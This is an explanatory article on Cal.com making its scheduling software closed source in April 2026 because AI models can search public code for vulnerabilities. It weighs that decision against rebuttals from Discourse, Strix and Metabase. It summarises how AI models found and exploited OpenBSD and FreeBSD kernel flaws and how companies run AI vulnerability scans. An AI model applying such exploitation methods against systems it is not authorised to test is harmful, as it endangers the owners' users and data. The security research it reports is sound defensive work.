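# Cal.com's move from open source to closed source over AI vulnerability hunting (April 2026)

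## Cal.com, its licences and the April 2026 announcement

Cal.com makes scheduling software. A customer publishes a booking link, and other people use it to pick a free time in that customer's calendar. For about five years the company kept its source code public on the code-hosting site GitHub. On Tuesday 14 April 2026 it announced that the code behind its commercial service was now private. Its co-founder and chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet (2026), gave one reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*: AI systems can now search public code for security flaws, which puts customers' data at risk. The company kept a reduced version, called Cal.diy, available for anyone to use and change.

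Such a flaw, usually called a vulnerability, lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another customer's bookings. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. As an example of what AI could now find, Pumfleet cited a 27-year-old vulnerability in a BSD operating system. It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* attributed that discovery to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced the same month and restricted access to because of its skill at this kind of work.

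Companies had left open source before. Sharma (2026), in *Cal.com Went Closed Source and Nobody Bought the Excuse*, names Elasticsearch, Redis and Terraform, all widely used infrastructure software, and says their makers at least admitted that they needed the money. Cal.com cited security instead. It also went further than most companies that drop open source, which, according to FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree*, usually keep the code readable and only restrict what others may do with it.

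### What the software does and what it stores

In the basic product, as VentureBeat described it in 2022, an organiser sends a link, the invitee chooses one of several time slots, and the meeting goes into everyone's calendar. The company has also built team scheduling, automatic reminders, forms that route a visitor to the right salesperson, video calls, and an interface that lets other companies embed booking pages in their own products.

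The software needs to see when the organiser is busy. According to the Google Calendar instructions in *Cal.com (formerly Calendso)*, a copy of the old README (the front page of the project's code repository), whoever installs the software has to request permission to read calendars and change the events in them. Any service with the same integration needs the same kind of access, so an attacker who broke in could reach much more than the bookings.

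Bookings also hold a good deal of information, as the fixes listed in the company's monthly customer update suggest. Puac's *Changelog* reports one fix for booking notes, into which people could inject web code, another for a setting that failed to hide the organiser's email address from attendees, and a third that added missing permission checks to the code that charges payments. Some appointments are sensitive even without notes or payments. The company's profile page, *Connect a billion people by 2031 through calendar scheduling*, lists clinics, law firms, financial advisers and universities among its users, and says that clinics can book patients on pages that meet the requirements of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. It also names Coinbase, Deel, Ramp, Udemy and Vercel as clients, and reports users in more than 100 countries and "millions" of bookings. The service is free for individuals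 and costs $12 per user per month for teams and $28 for larger organisations, with enterprise prices negotiated.

### How the company grew

Peer Richelsen, now the chairman, started the project in 2021 under the name Calendso. The leading product, Calendly, was closed source, and according to the company's older open letter, *About Cal.com, Inc*, a web search for "calendly open source" had turned up nothing. Pumfleet joined within weeks. Version 1.0 came out on 15 September 2021, and the company took the name Cal.com the same month.

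In its coverage of the 2026 announcement, the technology site ZDNet mistakenly says Cal.com was founded in 2022, in a passage that Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* reprinted. The company gives 2021 as its founding year, the README dates the first release to September 2021, and VentureBeat wrote in 2022 that the product had appeared "last year".

Investors put $7.4 million into Cal.com in late 2021 and another $25 million in 2022, in a round led by Seven Seven Six, the venture firm of Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. According to the open letter, the combined $32.4 million was meant to give the company time to build something widely used before it had to earn much from it. The letter also acknowledges that open-source companies struggle early on to capture the value they create. Sacra, an outside investment-research firm, estimates in its profile *Cal.com* that annual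 recurring revenue was $6.2 million at the end of 2025 and $10 million in July 2026, about 60% of it from enterprise contracts.

By April 2026 the project had about 41,000 stars on GitHub and 947 contributors, according to Sharma. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure programmers' interest rather than use. Cal.com also claimed to be the largest project built with Next.js, a popular open-source JavaScript framework for web applications. ZDNet repeated the claim without saying how size was measured, but the codebase was clearly large and well known. This matters for the security argument because a larger codebase gives attackers more places to look, while being well known attracts more people who might report vulnerabilities.

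### The licences before April 2026

Code is copyrighted as soon as someone writes it, so other people need permission to copy or change it. A licence is that permission in writing. Software is open source if its licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code. Open source licences differ mainly in the conditions they set for doing so.

The MIT licence lets anyone use the code in any product, including a closed commercial one, as long as they keep the copyright notice. The GPL, which is older than the AGPL (GNU Affero General Public License), requires anyone who distributes a modified program to provide its source too. That requirement doesn't apply to a company that runs the program on its own servers and gives customers access through a browser, because it never distributes a copy. The AGPL also covers this case, requiring anyone who offers a modified version over a network to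 make the source available to its users.

Cal.com began under the MIT licence and moved to the AGPL as it grew. Pumfleet, in *Changing to AGPLv3 and introducing the Enterprise Edition*, explained that big technology companies had devoured MIT-licensed projects. Under the AGPL, a competitor could still run Cal.com's code as a service but had to share its improvements.

Even then, Cal.com was open core, meaning that the main code was open source but some paid features came under a commercial licence. According to the README, 99% of the code was under the AGPL and 1% was commercial, with the commercial part in a folder named "/ee" for Enterprise Edition. The rule of thumb was that "singleplayer" features were open and "multiplayer" ones were not. The 1% figure understates the folder's value, because it held the features that large organisations pay for, and Sacra estimates that those customers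 now bring in most of the revenue.

The commercial licence applied wherever the software ran. Mann, a consultant who runs his own copy, quotes its central term in his notes, *Cal.com*: nobody could use the enterprise code in production without a paid subscription covering the correct number of users. Anyone could still read the code, because it was in the same public repository. This arrangement is usually called "source-available". It is not open source, although Pumfleet wrote of "open-sourcing" the Enterprise Edition in his post on the AGPL. In the same post, he said that publishing the enterprise code would improve security because researchers could review it, but in 2026 he argued the opposite.

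The AGPL binds those who receive the code but not the copyright owner, who can release the same code on other terms as well. Hundreds of outsiders had helped to write Cal.com's code, but the README's comparison of the two licences includes a line for a contributor licence agreement, a contract in which outside programmers grant the company rights in whatever they submit. Such contracts usually allow a later change of licence. Without these rights, Cal.com would have had to ask each contributor, or rewrite their parts, before it could put AGPL code into a closed product or reissue it under MIT.

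### Hosted and self-hosted

Customers could use Cal.com in two ways, and still can. In the hosted service (software as a service, or SaaS), the program runs on servers the company controls, and customers use it through a browser without receiving a copy of the server program. In self-hosting, the customer installs a copy on its own server, keeps the data there, and handles updates and security. The open letter presented self-hosting as a main attraction of open source, on the grounds that governments, healthcare providers and other regulated bodies often have to self-host.

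Closing the code hides more when the software is hosted than when customers install it. An attacker can get a copy of an installed program and reverse-engineer it, whatever the licence says. With a hosted service, an outsider sees only what the server sends back, so making the repository private denies them information about how the program works.

### What changed in April 2026

Before the announcement, Cal.com maintained a public and a private repository side by side for a period, according to *Moving to closed-source*, an account by Williams, the company's head of engineering. Engineers kept a branch of the private repository in step with the public code, used it to work out which commercial features to remove, and copied security fixes in both directions. Williams doesn't say when this began. Pumfleet's announcement adds that the production code, which runs the commercial service, had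 by then "significantly diverged" from the public version, with major rewrites of how the service checks users' identities and handles data. Some of what the company was protecting on 14 April may therefore never have been public.

According to Sharma, Cal.com's blog published a guest post on 13 April by Huzaifa Ahmad, chief executive of Hex Security, about AI finding vulnerabilities faster than teams can fix them. Cal.com made its announcement on the 14th. On the 15th, Pumfleet wrote on LinkedIn that "Open source is dead", and ZDNet and Slashdot covered the story that day. It's FOSS covered it on the 17th.

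Cal.com did not delete its public repository. It renamed it, from calcom/cal.com to calcom/cal.diy, after taking out the commercial features, and replaced the AGPL with the MIT licence. The main changes were these:

| Code | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core scheduling features | Public, AGPL | Public as Cal.diy, MIT |
| Enterprise features | Public to read, commercial licence | Private |
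| Rewritten production systems | Already different from the public version | Private |

Because the repository was only renamed, it kept its history and its following. OpenAlternative's directory entry *Cal.com* showed 50,443 stars in late November 2026. The history also includes the older code. In *Cal.diy*, a Hacker News discussion started by petecooper, a commenter pointed out that the enterprise features can still be read there and that nothing in the old licence stops people from using the old version. That seems right for the AGPL code, since changing a licence does not cancel the permission given with earlier copies. Using the code in the enterprise folder still requires a subscription.

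Puac wrote that access and accounts would not change for customers of the hosted service, and that organisations self-hosting the enterprise edition would be invited to the private repository. The production code is therefore closed to the public but still open to these organisations, and each is one more place from which it could leak. A customer in the Hacker News thread quoted an email in which Cal.com said it would stop publishing Docker images, which are ready-to-run packages of the software, so self-hosting teams would have to build their own. Cal.com also asked them not to use Cal.diy, which it did not intend for enterprises. The program's front page, *Cal.diy*, recommends it only for personal, non-production use.

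Cal.com said in the announcement that it hoped to return to open source as "the security landscape evolves", and Pumfleet told ZDNet that the company would open its code again if the situation changed. He gave no date and did not say how anyone could tell that the situation had changed.

Reactions fell into three camps. Pumfleet and Richelsen hold that a company that looks after other people's data has to close its code because AI has made public code too dangerous. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, responded to Cal.com by announcing that it would keep its own code open. Many others who favour open code argue that defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers to find and fix flaws first. Sharma and many commenters on Slashdot and Hacker News believe that Cal.com wanted more of its users to pay and used AI as an excuse.

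## Cal.com's case for closing its code

Breaking into an application used to take a skilled, experienced attacker a lot of time. Pumfleet argued in the announcement that even then, people lacked the time, attention and patience to find every flaw. On that view, a company could publish its code because few strangers would study it closely. AI removes this protection, since anyone can now have a model search an entire public codebase for flaws. Publishing code has become "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". To protect its customers' bookings, Cal.com closed its code, which Pumfleet called an imperfect solution that would reduce the risk.

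He put it more strongly to ZDNet, saying in passages that Slashdot reprinted that "100x more hackers" were now studying the blueprint. He gave no source for the figure, so he seems to have meant it loosely. Richelsen added that open-source security had always relied on people to find and fix problems, and that AI attackers were now exploiting that openness. Strix, which sells AI security testing and had been reporting flaws to Cal.com for weeks, replied in *Open Source Isn't Dead* (2026). The reply quotes Pumfleet as saying that AI has made scanning and exploiting code "near zero-cost". Strix accepted that AI had changed security this much but disagreed that hiding code was the answer.

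According to the personal blog rentierdigital, Richelsen also said that any open-source application is at risk and should make its code private, or at least the sensitive parts. This claim is much broader than the announcement's because it also covers programs that people install, for which closing the code hides less than it does for a hosted service.

Pumfleet also told ZDNet, "We want to be a scheduling company, not a cybersecurity company." The argument is that if everyone can search the code, the company has to find and fix flaws before anyone else finds them, which takes engineers' time away from scheduling. Closing the code relieves some of that pressure, but a company that stores other people's calendars still has to do a lot of security work.

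### Why Cal.com doesn't trust its own scans

Pumfleet wrote that each AI security product finds different vulnerabilities in the same code, so none of them is a reliable "source of truth" about whether it is secure. This is his answer to the objection that Cal.com could run the same AI tools itself and fix whatever they found. If one scanner found everything, Cal.com could run it before each release and then publish the code with some confidence. Without such a scanner, a clean result only means that one tool found nothing at the time.

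At a press conference at Web Summit Vancouver, a technology event, in May 2026, he said Cal.com was running six AI scanners in parallel and "they all find different things", according to apenwarr's (2026) transcript in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*. In another session he attributed this to the general inconsistency of AI models, pointing out that Claude and a GPT model will review the same code change differently. He gave no figures for how much the six scanners' findings overlapped.

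Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) supports him on this point. Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects and speeds up websites, built an AI system to look for vulnerabilities in its own software and ran it across 128 code repositories. Different models given the same target each found a different share of the bugs. A single run of an early version found only about half of what several runs would find, and it tended to find the simpler bugs. Repeat runs of the full system were still finding new bugs. Cloudflare declines to estimate how many bugs the system misses, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real codebase.

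Cloudflare responded by scanning more. It swaps models in and out, uses one to look for flaws and a different one to try to disprove them, and directs new searches to code that earlier ones barely covered. This finds more bugs but still can't prove that none are left.

Because scanners disagree, outsiders who run many scans can find a flaw that the company's own scans miss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each scan has a 5% chance of finding a particular subtle flaw, independently of the others. If the company runs six scans, there is about a 74% chance that all of them miss it. If outsiders run 100 scans of the same public code, the chance that at least one finds it is over 99%. Now suppose that hiding the code cuts the outsiders' chance to 1% per scan, while the company's stays at 5% because it can still read everything. The chance that 100 outside scans find the flaw then falls to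 63%.

Real scans aren't independent, but the example shows that Pumfleet treats two separate claims as one. Because scanners disagree, some flaws will probably survive Cal.com's own checks, whether the code is public or private. Hiding the code helps only if it makes those flaws harder for outsiders to find (the drop from 5% to 1% in the example), and the disagreement between scanners doesn't show how large that effect is. Cal.com could also scan more. In the example, running 60 scans instead of six would cut its chance of missing the flaw to about 5%.

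### Obscurity as one layer

Critics quickly called the move "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Security specialists have long warned against using it as the main defence, because the system has no other protection if the secret gets out. Using it in addition to other defences is less controversial.

Cal.com's defenders claimed only that closing the code added a layer of security. In a Hacker News discussion of Strix's article, comments written as "we" on the company's behalf said that it was combining obscurity with AI scanning of its own code, manual penetration testing (hiring people to try to break in) and bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. One comment also said that Strix's scanner had missed many vulnerabilities that other products found, so adopting AI scanners "just isn't enough".

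This is a better argument than the vault comparison, which suggests that a burglar needs only the blueprints to reach the money. It is also close to the view of Huzaifa Ahmad, the company's outside source on AI attacks. In his guest post on Cal.com's blog, *AI Is Finding Critical Vulnerabilities Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, he warned that closed source "doesn't make you safe by default".

### What Anthropic announced a week earlier

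On 7 April 2026, a week before Cal.com's announcement, the AI company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to a group of large companies, the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could start fixing flaws before attackers had a similar model.

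*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes almost exactly the kind of search that worried Pumfleet. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then read through the files, guessed at flaws and ran the program to test their guesses. Another copy checked the reports and threw out the trivial ones.

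Finding and exploiting flaws took much less skill than before. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to run their own commands on a remote machine, and had a complete working exploit by morning. The work was cheap compared with expert labour, though the cost was not close to zero. About a thousand runs on one operating system cost just under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. The run that found the most serious one cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

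Mythos was also much better at exploiting flaws than Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was good at finding them but rarely managed to exploit them unaided. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

The founders used both Claude Opus and Mythos as evidence. Pumfleet told ZDNet that "Claude Opus can scour the code to find vulnerabilities", and the reporter, Steven Vaughan-Nichols, noted that the move was about the risks from modern AI tools in general, not Mythos. The timing fits that account, since Cal.com had been maintaining separate public and private repositories before the announcement. Opus is a fair example of AI finding flaws. But Pumfleet also wrote of AI "identifying and exploiting vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed", and the best evidence for that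 came from Mythos, which most attackers couldn't get.

Carlini and colleagues also used Mythos Preview to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. They gave it the programs in the form that customers receive and had it reconstruct plausible source code. This method needs a copy of the program, which outsiders don't have for a hosted service like Cal.com's.

### The 27-year-old flaw in "the BSD kernel"

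Pumfleet wrote that AI had found the 27-year-old vulnerability in "the BSD kernel" and generated working exploits within hours. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls everything else on the machine. But BSD is a family of operating systems descended from the same university project, and its members, including OpenBSD and FreeBSD, have separate kernels. It's FOSS noticed part of the problem, saying that Pumfleet had misattributed a bug that was in OpenBSD.

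Carlini and colleagues describe two findings that together match his sentence:

| | OpenBSD | FreeBSD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age of the flaw | 27 years | 17 years |
| What an attacker could do | Crash the machine remotely | Take full control of the machine remotely |
| Result | Report of a remote crash | Complete working exploit after several hours |

The OpenBSD flaw is in the code for TCP, the protocol that computers use to send data reliably over the internet. The receiving computer acknowledges the pieces of data that have arrived, and since 1998 OpenBSD has supported acknowledgements that can list pieces with gaps between them. An attacker could send one with an impossible starting number and make the kernel write to an invalid memory address and crash. Repeated crashes could take down a company's network, but the attacker couldn't read any data this way.

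The FreeBSD flaw was worse and affected machines running NFS, a service for sharing files over a network. The program set aside 96 bytes for one piece of incoming data but accepted up to 400, and the excess overwrote memory that determined what the kernel did next. With no human help after the initial prompt, Mythos Preview split its attack into six requests, which together added the attacker's key to the list of keys that allow login with full control.

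Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026) had already described an AI exploiting the same FreeBSD flaw. Staff at Calif, a security research firm, reported that they asked Claude to write an exploit on 29 March and had one about eight hours later, after Claude had worked for roughly four. Claude wrote two versions, and both worked the first time. Calif is probably the independent firm that Carlini and colleagues say got Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw with human guidance.

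Pumfleet appears to have combined the age of the OpenBSD flaw with the FreeBSD exploit. Both reports on FreeBSD give a time in hours, but neither of Anthropic's accounts says that the OpenBSD demonstration took hours. His wording would therefore lack support even if any demonstration that crashes a machine counted as an exploit. The mistake makes the example sound more impressive than it was, because the OpenBSD flaw could not have exposed anyone's data.

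The corrected example still supports his main point. AI found a flaw that people had missed for 17 years in well-known public code, and turned it into a way to take over a server within hours. It is less clear how much this applies to Cal.com. Both flaws involved memory-handling errors, which are common in operating systems written in C. They are also easy to confirm, because a tool can detect the invalid memory access. Flaws in web applications are typically logic errors, such as letting one customer open another's booking. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview found many of these too, but gave no details because the ones they had reported were still unpatched.

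### Defending without the best model

Pumfleet developed the argument in a second Web Summit session, a conversation with Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale. Pennarun posted the conversation on his blog, apenwarr. Pumfleet complained that a model now existed that might be able to break Cal.com's code completely, and that he had no good way to prepare because he had no access to it.

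He also worried about what would happen when others caught up. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already released powerful models that anyone could download and run. If someone released an equivalent of Mythos in the same way, he asked, would everyone who could run it be able to hack into almost any system? The original developer could not withdraw such a model or refuse service to criminals. Anthropic had similarly warned in April that these capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. Pumfleet thought governments might need to "equalize" access, perhaps through export controls or new laws, much as they regulate stock markets so that everyone can trade fairly.

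Pennarun was more optimistic. Most software has never had a security review, he said, and even companies that pay for reviews usually get only one or two a year. AI can check every change as programmers make it. If defenders get the best tools first, they can fix old flaws and prevent new ones, so he expected software to become harder to attack. For this reason, he considered Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos a gift to defenders, although he suspected marketing had played some part in it.

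But Pennarun's forecast depends on companies caring enough about security to do the work, which he admitted was "a stretch". He also expected the most capable models to become very expensive. In his view, makers of critical infrastructure would have to pay for them, and small teams that couldn't afford to should keep their software off the public internet. Cal.com can't follow that advice, because strangers need to open its booking pages. Pumfleet's worry about access also seems reasonable given Pennarun's remark at the press conference that having even a slightly better model for finding vulnerabilities than anyone else gives "an incredibly big advantage".

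Cal.com might have been able to get access, however. In its April announcement, Anthropic invited maintainers of open-source software to apply, and Cal.com remained open source for another week. Anthropic had not promised to accept everyone, and it might not have considered scheduling software critical. Pumfleet did not say in either session whether Cal.com had applied.

Access has widened since then. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that about 150 more organisations would join. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access for which qualifying security professionals can apply, and the models available include a newer Mythos model. Pumfleet's complaint was accurate for most companies in the spring, but it is now a weaker reason to keep the code closed.

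### The strongest version of the argument

Cal.com's case doesn't depend on the BSD example, or on there being a hundred times more hackers. A more careful version would go like this:

1. AI lets people with little skill or money find serious flaws in public code and exploit them.
2. Cal.com can't find all of its own flaws first, however many scanners it can afford.
3. Attackers who can only interact with the running service will find fewer of those flaws, or take longer to find them.
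4. Cal.com can go on testing its private code with full access, so secrecy costs attackers more than it costs the company.
5. A breach would hurt customers more than losing the right to read the code does.

Some independent opinion supports this version. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicts that open-source software will be the most targeted because vulnerabilities are easier to find in source code. He also expects AI to become good at finding flaws in closed programs soon, but he is talking about tools that have a copy of the shipped product.

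Attackers have other advantages too. As one Slashdot commenter pointed out, an AI attack that fails costs the attacker very little, while a bad AI-written security fix can open a new hole or destroy data. Another noted that each new model forces defenders to search their code all over again before an attacker does. (The first of these commenters doubted that closing the code would help Cal.com, because the private version was unlikely to differ enough from the public one.)

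Almost all of this can be tested. Evidence from Anthropic and Calif largely establishes that AI can find and exploit serious flaws in public code, at least in operating systems. Cloudflare's experience makes it very likely that any affordable amount of scanning will miss some flaws.

The claim that secrecy slows attackers down is much less certain, and the whole case depends on it. Pumfleet's evidence is an estimate from Hex Security that open-source applications are five to ten times easier to hack. A proper test would have the same AI attack the same hosted application with and without access to its source code. The effect may be smaller than in the past, because Carlini and colleagues warn that defences which mainly make an attack tedious may become much weaker now that a model can do tedious steps quickly. Hiding code is largely a defence of this kind, since an attacker can still learn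 how a service behaves by sending it enough requests.

Whether secrecy hurts attackers more than it hurts Cal.com depends partly on how many flaws outsiders were finding and reporting while the code was public. It also depends on how much the private code differs from the old public version, which anyone can still download and search for flaws that the two share.

Only the choice between customers' safety and their freedom to read the code is mainly a question of values. Pumfleet told ZDNet that the company would not risk sensitive booking data "for our love of open source". Someone who values open source more could accept every factual claim in the list and still disagree with him. But if hiding the code barely slows attackers, Cal.com has gained very little by closing it, even by Pumfleet's standard.

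## The case for keeping the code public

Sam Saffron, a co-founder of Discourse, published a reply to Cal.com in April 2026. Like Cal.com, Discourse sells a hosted service built on public code, and its team had been using AI to find many old flaws in that code. Saffron agreed that open-source companies had to adapt. He cited OpenAI's figures for its scanning product, Codex Security, which checked more than 1.2 million code changes in other people's repositories during a 30-day trial and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. But he thought Cal.com had drawn the wrong conclusion. He argued that attackers can study a web application without its source code, so closing the code mostly shuts out people who would have helped defend it.

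### What attackers can see anyway

A web application runs partly on the company's servers and partly in the visitor's browser. When someone opens a booking page, the server sends the browser a JavaScript program that displays the free times, checks what the visitor types and sends requests back. Anyone can read that program to learn which requests the server accepts and what they should contain. Saffron pointed out that AI makes reading it much easier. He said closing the repository "may hide some server-side implementation detail".

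That detail matters because the server decides who can see what. Strix's product page shows a sample access flaw, in which a program looks up an invoice by its ID without checking that it belongs to the customer. Someone with the source code can see that the check is missing. An outsider can still find the flaw by changing the ID in the browser's request, but that probably takes longer, because they first need another valid ID and the service may detect and block the attempts.

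In *Update #47*, a newsletter from the AI security company Secure Agentics, Corbridge leaned towards Cal.com's side because, he wrote, people testing a closed product can work out how it behaves but have to make assumptions about how its parts connect, which leaves AI much less to reason about. Pumfleet had claimed little more than this for Cal.com, saying only that closing the code would reduce the risk.

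Other critics replied that AI can now read closed programs too. FOSS Force quoted Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux company CIQ, who described an AI model that was given a 1986 Apple IIe program as raw machine code, reconstructed its logic, and found a missing error check. According to rentierdigital, the developer Peter Steinberger answered Richelsen with "bad news" and a screenshot of GPT-5.4-Cyber, an OpenAI security model, reverse-engineering closed software. Reverse-engineering this way requires a copy of the program, which outsiders don't have for a hosted service, so Saffron's point about the browser is a better objection to Cal.com's decision.

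Participants on Discourse's forum pointed out that closing the code can only hide flaws in the part that Cal.com wrote. Cal.com still depends on open-source components that other people maintain, and flaws in those become public regardless.

### How Discourse scans its own code

Saffron's alternative is to run the attackers' tools first. In every release cycle, Discourse has a leading AI model examine the whole codebase for several days:

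1. The system goes through hundreds of controllers one at a time, looking for possible vulnerabilities. A controller is a unit of server code that handles a group of related requests, such as those about user accounts.
2. For each possible vulnerability, an AI agent gets an isolated, fully working copy of Discourse and tries to write a test that fails because of the flaw.
3. If the agent can show that the flaw is real, the system passes it to a person. Otherwise, it doesn't count as an issue.
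4. The agent also supplies a possible fix, which the staff check.

A software test checks whether a program does what it should, and fails if it doesn't. For example, a test for whether a forum exposes private messages could log in as one user and request another user's message. The forum should refuse. If it returns the message, the test fails and the flaw is real. Developers can later run the same test to confirm that the fix works.

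This procedure deals well with false alarms, which would otherwise take up much of the staff's time. It does nothing about flaws that the first step misses, and looking at one controller at a time could miss problems that arise from how several parts interact. Cal.com's main reply to its critics, that each scanner misses flaws that others find, applies here. Saffron wrote that his scans catch "the same class of vulnerabilities" as an attacker's AI would, but an attacker could still find a different flaw of the same class. Discourse does get some variety by changing models. It was using GPT-5.4 when Saffron wrote and planned to use Claude Opus 4.7 next.

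Saffron estimated that a full scan with OpenAI's model could cost $2,000 at retail prices but only about $50 on a $200-a-month subscription, because AI companies heavily subsidised their plans. The year before, Discourse had spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside firms' scans, which he considered significantly worse. At the retail price, monthly scans would cost $24,000 a year, so much of the saving depended on the subsidy, though Saffron was confident that prices would fall. Attackers can buy the same subscriptions, but he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic also offered plans to many open-source companies and contributors. A company that closes its code might no longer qualify for those plans.

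One monthly release of Discourse included fixes for 50 security issues that these scans found. This is good evidence that AI scanning works, but weaker evidence for keeping code public, because Discourse's own team ran the scans and a closed-source company could do the same. The flaws were also already in public code, and no outsider had gotten them fixed before the scans.

Saffron's argument about motivation is more relevant. He wrote that public code creates "a useful urgency", because a company that expects strangers to study its code will look for flaws earlier, while one with closed code may wrongly assume it is safe. Cal.com would deny that this applies to it, since it says it tests its private code.

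How quickly fixes reach users also matters. Discourse can update every forum it hosts within hours, but people who host their own have to install the update themselves, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. One participant on Discourse's forum suggested letting self-hosted sites install security updates automatically, and another replied that there were good reasons not to.

### Strix's answer

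Strix, whose agents had found flaws in Cal.com's software, also argued that closing the code would not keep AI attackers out. Its agents specialise in black-box testing, or attacking a running application without seeing its code, and grey-box testing, where the tester has some inside information, such as an ordinary user's login. They operate a browser, watch the network traffic and send requests to the server. Strix says they can find complex logic errors this way, including ones that let requests get past permission checks. In its view, closing the repository removes "the good eyeballs" while attackers can still probe the running service.

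Strix recommends that companies have an AI agent attack every proposed code change before it goes live, and test again whenever they change their servers. Strix sells a product that does this, and its article ends by inviting readers to try it. Strix therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger and how well its agents work without source code. It also has a stake in open source, because its testing framework is public and had recently passed 24,000 stars on GitHub.

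However, the remedy works just as well on private code. Strix's product page lists PayPal and Uber among its users, and both run closed-source services. Ahmad, who also runs a security company, sides with Cal.com in his guest post but recommends almost the same thing: automated security testing built into development, with occasional human testing for more complex attacks. He too describes a shift towards outsourcing this work.

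Cal.com complained that Strix's scanner missed flaws that other products found, and Strix's article doesn't address this. Running one scanner on every change gives it more chances to catch a flaw it sometimes overlooks, but won't help with a flaw it can't recognise. Cal.com also said that Strix had been scanning its codebase. If so, the flaws Strix reported are an example of the outside help that public code attracts, but they don't show that Strix's agents would have found them without the code.

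### How much outsiders help

Pumfleet worried that because scanners give different results, an outsider might find a flaw that Cal.com had missed. The same differences support Saffron's argument that more people should be scanning. If each tool finds different flaws, contributors and independent researchers with different tools will find more of them than one company can.

The effect depends on how many of the people scanning the code want to help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each scan of public code has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, and that hiding the code cuts an outsider's chance to 1%. The company has already run six scans, and attackers run ten. Well-meaning outsiders scan the code only if it is public. Their scans and the attackers' scans happen in random order, and the company immediately fixes any flaw the well-meaning outsiders report.

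| Code | Helpful outside scans | Chance that an attacker finds the flaw first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private | 0 | 7% |
| Public | 10 | 24% |
| Public | 90 | 7% |
| Public | 990 | Under 1% |

In this example, publishing the code is safer only if helpful scans outnumber hostile ones by more than about nine to one. Slower fixes would raise the required ratio, because attackers could find the flaw after someone reported it but before the company fixed it. The ratio would rise further if some outsiders kept testing the service and reporting flaws after the code was closed.

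Outsiders have found important flaws by reading public code. Rudra, who covered Cal.com's decision for It's FOSS, cites two well-known examples, Heartbleed in the encryption software OpenSSL and Log4Shell in a logging tool for Java programs. Both flaws had been in public code for years before anyone reported them, so the examples also support Pumfleet's point about how much people miss.

AI has since produced many more useful reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said that AI-generated security reports used to be obviously wrong or low quality (quoted in Willison, 2026). "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched", he said in an interview published around the start of April, and open-source projects were now getting good reports of real flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that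 junk reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that his problem was now "high volume, high quality". He said that reports often ran to hundreds of lines and that AI was still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

Such accounts show that many people are willing to help, but not how many others find flaws and keep quiet. The ratio between the two groups is what matters, and it can't be worked out from these accounts alone.

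### A partial defence of Cal.com from Metabase

In *Welcome to the strip mining era of open source security*, Al-Sakran (2026) explains why so many people were sending security reports. His company, Metabase, which makes data-analysis software with public source code, used to get about ten a month, mostly trivial or mistaken. From January 2026 it got about ten a week, and many described real flaws, though most were not serious. He describes start-ups that scan the code of commercial open-source companies in bulk and send them the results with an advertisement for their own scanning service. He loosely estimates that there were about a thousand such services. Companies like Metabase and Cal.com therefore get free testing from people who want to sell to them, while volunteer projects, which have less money to spend, get less of it.

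Al-Sakran nevertheless called Cal.com's decision understandable. If one person's AI has found a flaw in public code, someone else's will probably find it soon, even if the first person keeps it secret. The company therefore has to fix the flaw immediately, whatever else its engineers had planned. Metabase seemed to hear about its serious flaws on Friday nights and holiday weekends. In theory, a closed-source company can look for flaws and fix them on its own schedule. Pumfleet similarly complained about having to act as a cybersecurity company.

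Al-Sakran also doubted that public code would remain safer in the long run. Open-source projects used to attract skilled researchers who wanted credit or a bounty. Now that AI does most of the searching, he argued, a company can pay for the scans itself, and the advantage of having outsiders do it largely disappears. This is a serious objection to Saffron, whose best results came from scans that Discourse ran itself. But Pumfleet can't easily use this part of Al-Sakran's argument, because it depends on a company's scans being able to replace everyone else's, and Pumfleet says that no set of scanners finds everything.

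Saffron wrote that Discourse's bug bounty programme worked better because researchers could read the code, but that the company had paused cash rewards because flaws had become so easy to find that it was hard to decide fairly who should be paid. Discourse still accepted reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Cal.com said that it wanted to find flaws internally rather than rely on the open-source community or hackers.

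Al-Sakran expected the pressure to ease eventually, leaving both open and closed software more secure. He also warned companies with closed code that a leak could now expose many vulnerabilities at once. His argument mainly supports closing code during a difficult period, and Cal.com has said it hopes to reopen its code.

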